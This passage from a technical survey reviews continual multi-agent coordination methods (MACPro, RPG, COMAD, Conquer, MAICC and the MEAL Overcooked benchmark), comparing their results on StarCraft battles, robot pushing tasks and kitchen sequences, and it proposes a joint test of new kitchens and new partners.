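Several differences might explain why CooT did better. In the benchmark, players see only a small part of the kitchen, the recipe changes after each delivery, and wrong deliveries lose points. The hand-written partners also differ more from the training partners than CooT's test partners did. Unfamiliar partners can't be the whole explanation, because the failure persisted with new partners trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers did not test CooT itself, so it is unclear whether its method of constructing training examples would help in these kitchens.

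## Learning a sequence of tasks as a team

The methods for adding partners keep the game fixed, but a kitchen can also get a new layout, a team can gain a member, or the goal can move. In continual coordination, such tasks arrive one after another, and the agents can no longer practise the earlier ones. Cross-Environment Cooperation avoids this restriction by keeping its whole range of kitchens available.

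Most methods for continual coordination train the whole team together on every task and then test the same agents together. The agents never play with an unfamiliar teammate, so these methods do not by themselves prepare them for one. In the lever game, an agent could still remember "always left" after training on a hundred other tasks and score 0 with a new teammate who pulls right.

### A head for each class of tasks

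*Multi-agent Continual Coordination via Progressive Task Contextualization* (2023) presents MACPro, the method that inspired Macop's separate heads. The agents' network has shared layers and several output heads, each specialising in one class of tasks. MACPro learns a compact representation of each task and uses it to determine when to add a head.

During a game, each MACPro agent predicts from local information which head is most relevant. The agents can therefore act without a central controller, but two agents that see different parts of the game could in principle choose different heads. In several benchmarks, MACPro came close to the best possible performance, while existing continual learning methods failed. *Learning to Coordinate with Anyone* argues that MACPro depends on a handcrafted environment, which is impractical when nobody can predict the tasks.

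### Shared relations and separate decisions

Yao, Lin and colleagues (2025) introduce a method called RPG in *From General Relation Patterns to Task-Specific Decision-Making in Continual Multi-Agent Coordination*. RPG shares the part of the network that recognises patterns across tasks, but gives each task its own part for choosing actions. They split the network this way because the same pattern can lead to different results in different tasks. In StarCraft, for example, several marines firing at one enemy is a recognisable pattern in battles of any size, but it can win the game with eight marines against nine and lose it with five against six.

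The shared part uses attention, which weights each teammate and enemy by how much it matters to the agent's decision. The weighted sum has the same length however many units there are, so one network can handle teams of different sizes. A hypernetwork then generates the decision layers from a task embedding, a short list of numbers that RPG learns for each task.

Two penalties limit forgetting. One discourages changes in the decision layers that the hypernetwork would generate for earlier tasks. The other protects the shared part like elastic weight consolidation (EWC), but estimates the importance of a weight θ as (gθ)², where g is the slope of the training loss with respect to θ. This approximates the squared change in the loss if the weight were set to zero. RPG scales the second penalty by the team's early success on the new task. If the team starts with 80% of the possible return, the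 penalty applies at 80% of its strength, and a team that starts with 10% is much freer to change.

Yao and colleagues trained teams on four battles in order: five marines against six, twelve against twelve, five against five, and eight against nine. Just after training on each battle, the RPG team won 87.5%, 100%, 100% and 91% of its games. When the researchers replaced the generated decision layers with ordinary ones, the win rate in the last battle fell to 59%. Removing the penalty on the shared part raised it to 95%, but the team then quickly lost its skill in the first battle. RPG also learned the last battle faster than MACPro, with a network of 112,000 weights compared with MACPro's 377,000.

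The team could also play some battles it had never trained on. With fifteen marines on each side, it won 96% of games, compared with 73% for EWC and 77% for Memory Aware Synapses (MAS). With three on each side, it won 87%, compared with 92% for MAS. All these battles involve identical units, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that RPG does not cover teams whose members have different abilities.

### Building a library of skills from recordings

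COMAD, from Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Multi-agent Continual Cooperation via Skill Partition and Reuse*, learns each task from recorded games, without playing it during training. For each set of recordings, it trains four components:

1. An encoder looks at the whole state and everybody's actions, and summarises what each agent is doing as a "skill".
2. A decoder learns to choose actions from the skill and the agent's own history, giving more weight to recorded actions that turned out well.
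3. A second encoder learns to infer the skill from the agent's own history, because the agent can't see the whole state during a game.
4. A density model learns which states are common in the recordings.

When recordings of a new task arrive, the program checks them with the earlier density models. If the states look familiar enough, it reuses the best-matching head, and otherwise it adds one. Training then has two stages. The first uses only the new recordings, and the second also favours actions that earlier skills would choose. In state s, the skill from task k has the weight

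Δₖ(s) = βₖ dₖ(s) / Σₗ βₗ dₗ(s),

where dₖ(s) is how common the state is in task k and βₖ is a constant. If the constants are equal and a state is three times as common in task 1 as in task 2, the two skills have weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

Xiao and colleagues compared methods on nine sequences of tasks, some with recordings of both expert and mediocre play. The scores are averages out of 100:

| Method | Average score |
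|---|---|
| COMAD | 64.3 |
| OWL, with a separate head for each task | 59.8 |
| Joint training on all tasks | 47.7 |
| Replay | 36.9 |
| EWC | 28.4 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 25.3 |

Joint training would normally set the upper limit, but here it used a single head, which had to fit conflicting tasks. A jointly trained network with several heads would have been a fairer reference. OWL's score suggests that separate heads account for most of COMAD's advantage over the single-head methods, and that reusing skills adds a smaller gain. COMAD scored lower than plain fine-tuning (47.1 against 60.7) when agents had to spread out over landmarks and the recordings showed mediocre play. It also did worse than joint training when the physics of a simulated robot changed between tasks.

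In one StarCraft sequence, skills transferred in both directions between tasks. After the first stage of training on five marines against six, the team won about 60% of those games. Using the same head, it also won nearly 30% of games with seven against eight, which it had not yet trained on. Later training on seven against eight raised the win rate in the smaller battle to about 80%.

Xiao and colleagues warn that checking whether states are familiar may be too crude a test of whether a skill is reusable. This would matter even more when partners change, because two cooks who need different responses may pass through nearly the same states in a familiar kitchen. A density model could then select the old head for both.

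### Teams of four-legged robots

In June 2026, Wang, Xiao and colleagues, in *Continual Quadruped Robots Coordination via Semantic Skill Discovery* (2026), applied a skill library to robots that push heavy objects to a target. Their method, Conquer, keeps a shared network frozen and stores each skill as a small adapter, a set of about 9,400 extra weights. It handles a new task in three steps:

1. It turns an image and a task description into a sentence, such as one about two robot dogs pushing a cuboid over rough ground. A language model converts the sentence into a list of numbers, and the program retrieves the skill with the closest description.
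2. It copies that skill's adapter and trains the copy on the new task by reinforcement learning.
3. It describes successful runs in the same way. If the description nearly matches an existing one, the new skill replaces the old entry, and otherwise the library grows.

The simulated sequence had fourteen tasks: six for one robot, then four for two robots and four for three. The objects were cubes, cuboids and triangular prisms on flat or rough ground. At the end of training, Conquer succeeded in 95.6% of runs, compared with 93.5% for joint training, 86.8% for EWC and 67.5% for plain fine-tuning. Conquer's average success on earlier tasks did not change after later training, whereas that of fine-tuning fell by 31.8 percentage points.

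Conquer avoids forgetting largely because training never changes the shared network or the stored adapters. The frozen network already succeeded in about 57% of runs on average before any task-specific training. Freezing also has a drawback. On the final task, where three robots push a prism over rough ground, fine-tuning reached 91.4% and Conquer 78.4%.

Written descriptions worked well for finding stored skills. With three differently worded descriptions of each task, 41 of the 42 queries retrieved the task's own skill. The other retrieved a skill that still succeeded in 97.9% of runs. Choosing skills at random lowered Conquer's average success to 73.4%. Descriptions were less reliable for predicting which skill would transfer to an unfamiliar task. For the final task, a skill for two robots on flat ground transferred better than two of the three skills whose descriptions were closest to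 the task's.

Wang and colleagues also ran teams of one to four real robots outdoors. In the reported runs, the robots pushed boxes from more than three metres away to within 0.8 metres of the target. The researchers had given these policies new action layers and extra training for the hardware, so the runs show that the behaviour can work on real robots but do not test continual learning on them. The descriptions cover the number of robots, the ground and the object, but not how a particular teammate behaves.

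### Adapting from recorded games

*Multi-Agent In-Context Coordination via Decentralized Memory Retrieval* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces MAICC, which leaves the network's weights unchanged when a new task arrives. Each agent retrieves recorded games that resemble its current situation, and a transformer uses them to choose the next action.

The method needs a large set of recordings from many tasks in advance. Jiang and colleagues produced these by training teams with an established reinforcement learning method. A central model learns to summarise games from what all the agents saw. A separate model for each agent then learns to produce similar summaries from only that agent's view.

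On a new task, the team plays several trial games. In game t of T, the share of the memory that comes from the original recordings is

βₜ = exp(−λt/T),

and the rest comes from the trial games. With λ = 2, for example, this share is 37% halfway through and 14% at the end. Among similar games, the agents favour those with a high team return and a high predicted contribution from the individual agent, so that an agent doesn't copy a teammate who did nothing while the others succeeded.

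MAICC adapted faster than the alternatives in all six groups of unseen tasks. In the most varied group, it averaged 14.5 by the last trial game. This fell to 11.2 when it used only the original recordings and to 12.2 when it used only the trial games. Each test started with an empty record of trial games, so the experiment measured how quickly a team adapts but did not test how well it handles an earlier task that returns. All the agents used the same trained model and adapted together.

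### Twenty kitchens in a row

Besides the partner sequence described earlier, Tomilin and colleagues also tested continual learning on sequences of generated Overcooked kitchens. Level 1 kitchens are small and open. Level 2 adds distance and narrow passages, and level 3 often separates the cooks, so they have to pass items over counters. The two cooks trained together for 100 million steps in each of 20 kitchens.

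The best method, PackNet, gives each task its own part of the network. After training on a task, it removes the less useful connections, freezes the rest and leaves the freed capacity for later tasks. Later training can build on an earlier task's weights but can't overwrite them. However, the network eventually runs out of capacity. If 20 tasks shared it equally, each would have only 5% of the weights to train.

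As in the partner sequence, a score of 1 matches the best cook working alone:

| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Forgetting, level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| EWC | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| A-GEM, a replay method | 1.17 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| Online EWC | 1.61 | 1.34 | 1.13 | 0.00 |
| PackNet | 1.75 | 1.38 | 1.29 | 0.00 |

PackNet's lead over online EWC is clear only on level 3. The ranking also depends on the underlying reinforcement learning algorithm. With an algorithm that updates the agents one at a time, online EWC reached 1.80 on level 1 and PackNet reached 1.63.

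### Why short sequences misled

The number of kitchens changed the results even more. These are the level 1 scores for sequences of three lengths:

| Method | 10 kitchens | 20 kitchens | 100 kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 1.60 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Online EWC | 1.55 | 1.61 | 1.45 |

After ten kitchens, the two methods look equally good. The difference comes from how their penalties add up. Suppose a weight has the same importance F in every kitchen. With standard EWC, the total penalty on changing it after k kitchens is proportional to kF. Because online EWC fades old tasks by a factor of 0.9, its total is proportional to

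F · (1 − 0.9ᵏ) / (1 − 0.9).

After ten kitchens, the total is 10F for standard EWC and 6.5F for online EWC. After 100, the totals are 100F and almost exactly 10F. By then, standard EWC restricts the shared layers so much that the team can barely learn anything new, while online EWC still lets them change.

A team can have a low forgetting score and still have this problem. In the 20-kitchen sequence, EWC's forgetting on level 1 was only 0.02, but it learned new kitchens much more slowly than a fresh team would. PackNet ranked first over 20 kitchens, but it may not stay first in a sequence that uses up its capacity. The 100-kitchen comparison doesn't test this because it covers only the two versions of EWC.

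### Larger teams

Tomilin and colleagues also varied the number of cooks, using online EWC. These are the results on level 2:

| Cooks | Score | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 1.34 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 1.43 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 1.03 | 0.69 |

Adding a third cook still helped, but adding a fourth lowered the score and sharply increased forgetting. When more cooks learn at once, it is harder to tell whose action earned a reward, and the cooks get in one another's way. The experiment doesn't separate these causes because the kitchens stayed the same size as the team grew. In a simulated battle game, forgetting was also generally higher in larger teams. In a game about covering landmarks, forgetting stayed flat as teams grew while scores fell, perhaps because the larger teams had learned less and so had less to forget.

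Agents can keep a steady score while changing how they divide the work. To check for this, the researchers measured how much the cooks' action choices differed from each other and how far this difference shrank after later training. In one level 1 experiment, online EWC had a forgetting score of 0.06 for soup and 0.28 for this measure. A partner that had learned the original division of labour might then find both cooks doing its job. The measure is only a rough guide. Plain fine-tuning scored 0.00 on it, which would suggest perfect retention, even though the team had lost nearly all its ability to deliver soup.

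### What a task label gives away

MEAL gives the agents a label for the kitchen they are in during both training and testing. The network takes this label as an input and also uses it to select an output head. The label matters mainly for selecting the right head, since removing it from the input made almost no difference, but replacing the separate heads with a shared one cut scores to about a third.

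With a label, the agents don't have to notice that the task has changed, decide whether they have seen it before, or find the matching behaviour. These steps may be fairly easy in a fully visible kitchen, because the walls and counters identify the layout before anyone moves. A partner's habits show only during play, so supplying the label simplifies MEAL's partner sequence much more than its kitchen sequence.

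The methods in this line of work differ in how they find the right behaviour:

| Method | What it keeps from earlier tasks | How it selects behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| MACPro | Shared layers and heads | Each agent predicts a head from local information |
| RPG | Network weights, their importance and task embeddings | A task embedding |
| COMAD | Heads and density models | A task label in the experiments, although a few sampled states can also select a head |
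| Conquer | Adapters and their descriptions | An image and a written task description |
| MAICC | Recorded games from many tasks | Similarity to the current game |
| PackNet in MEAL | Frozen parts of the network | A task label |

### New tasks and new partners together

MEAL comes closest to a joint test because it contains both kinds of sequence, but it runs them separately. Tomilin and colleagues say future work should aim for methods that handle both changes together. Concord, by Guan and colleagues, learns to work with people one after another, but Yao and colleagues point out that it does not address changes in the number of agents.

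Simply changing the kitchen and the partner at the same time would not be enough. Suppose a learner trains with partner A in kitchen 1 and then with partner B in kitchen 2. These invented scores come from a test at the end:

| | Kitchen 1 | Kitchen 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Partner A | 90 | 20 |
| Partner B | 20 | 90 |

The learner does well in both combinations from training, so it appears to have forgotten nothing. But it may have learned to identify the partner by the kitchen and ignore what the partner does, and only testing the swapped combinations would show this. A joint test would therefore have to pair earlier and new kitchens with earlier and new partners in every combination, including familiar kitchens and partners that the learner has never met together.

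The new partners should come from other algorithms or from people, and the learner should receive no label for the kitchen or the partner. Running the same test with labels would show how much of any drop in performance comes from failing to recognise the kitchen or partner. The comparison also needs a learner trained on all the combinations at once, to separate the effect of learning them in sequence from their difficulty.

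Such a test is unlikely to need too much computing time. Ten kitchens and eight partners make 80 combinations. MEAL runs 100 million steps in about two minutes, so one pass through the combinations, with 100 million steps on each, would take under three hours. Training a separate agent for each combination, to estimate the best possible score, would take about as long again.

Finding suitable partners is harder. Most trained partners have been trained in only one kitchen. If a partner couldn't navigate a new layout, the experiment would test how well the learner copes with an incompetent teammate instead of whether it remembers a convention. The partners would have to be competent in every kitchen and keep recognisable habits. Hand-written planners could do this, as could partners trained across many layouts with Cross-Environment Cooperation.
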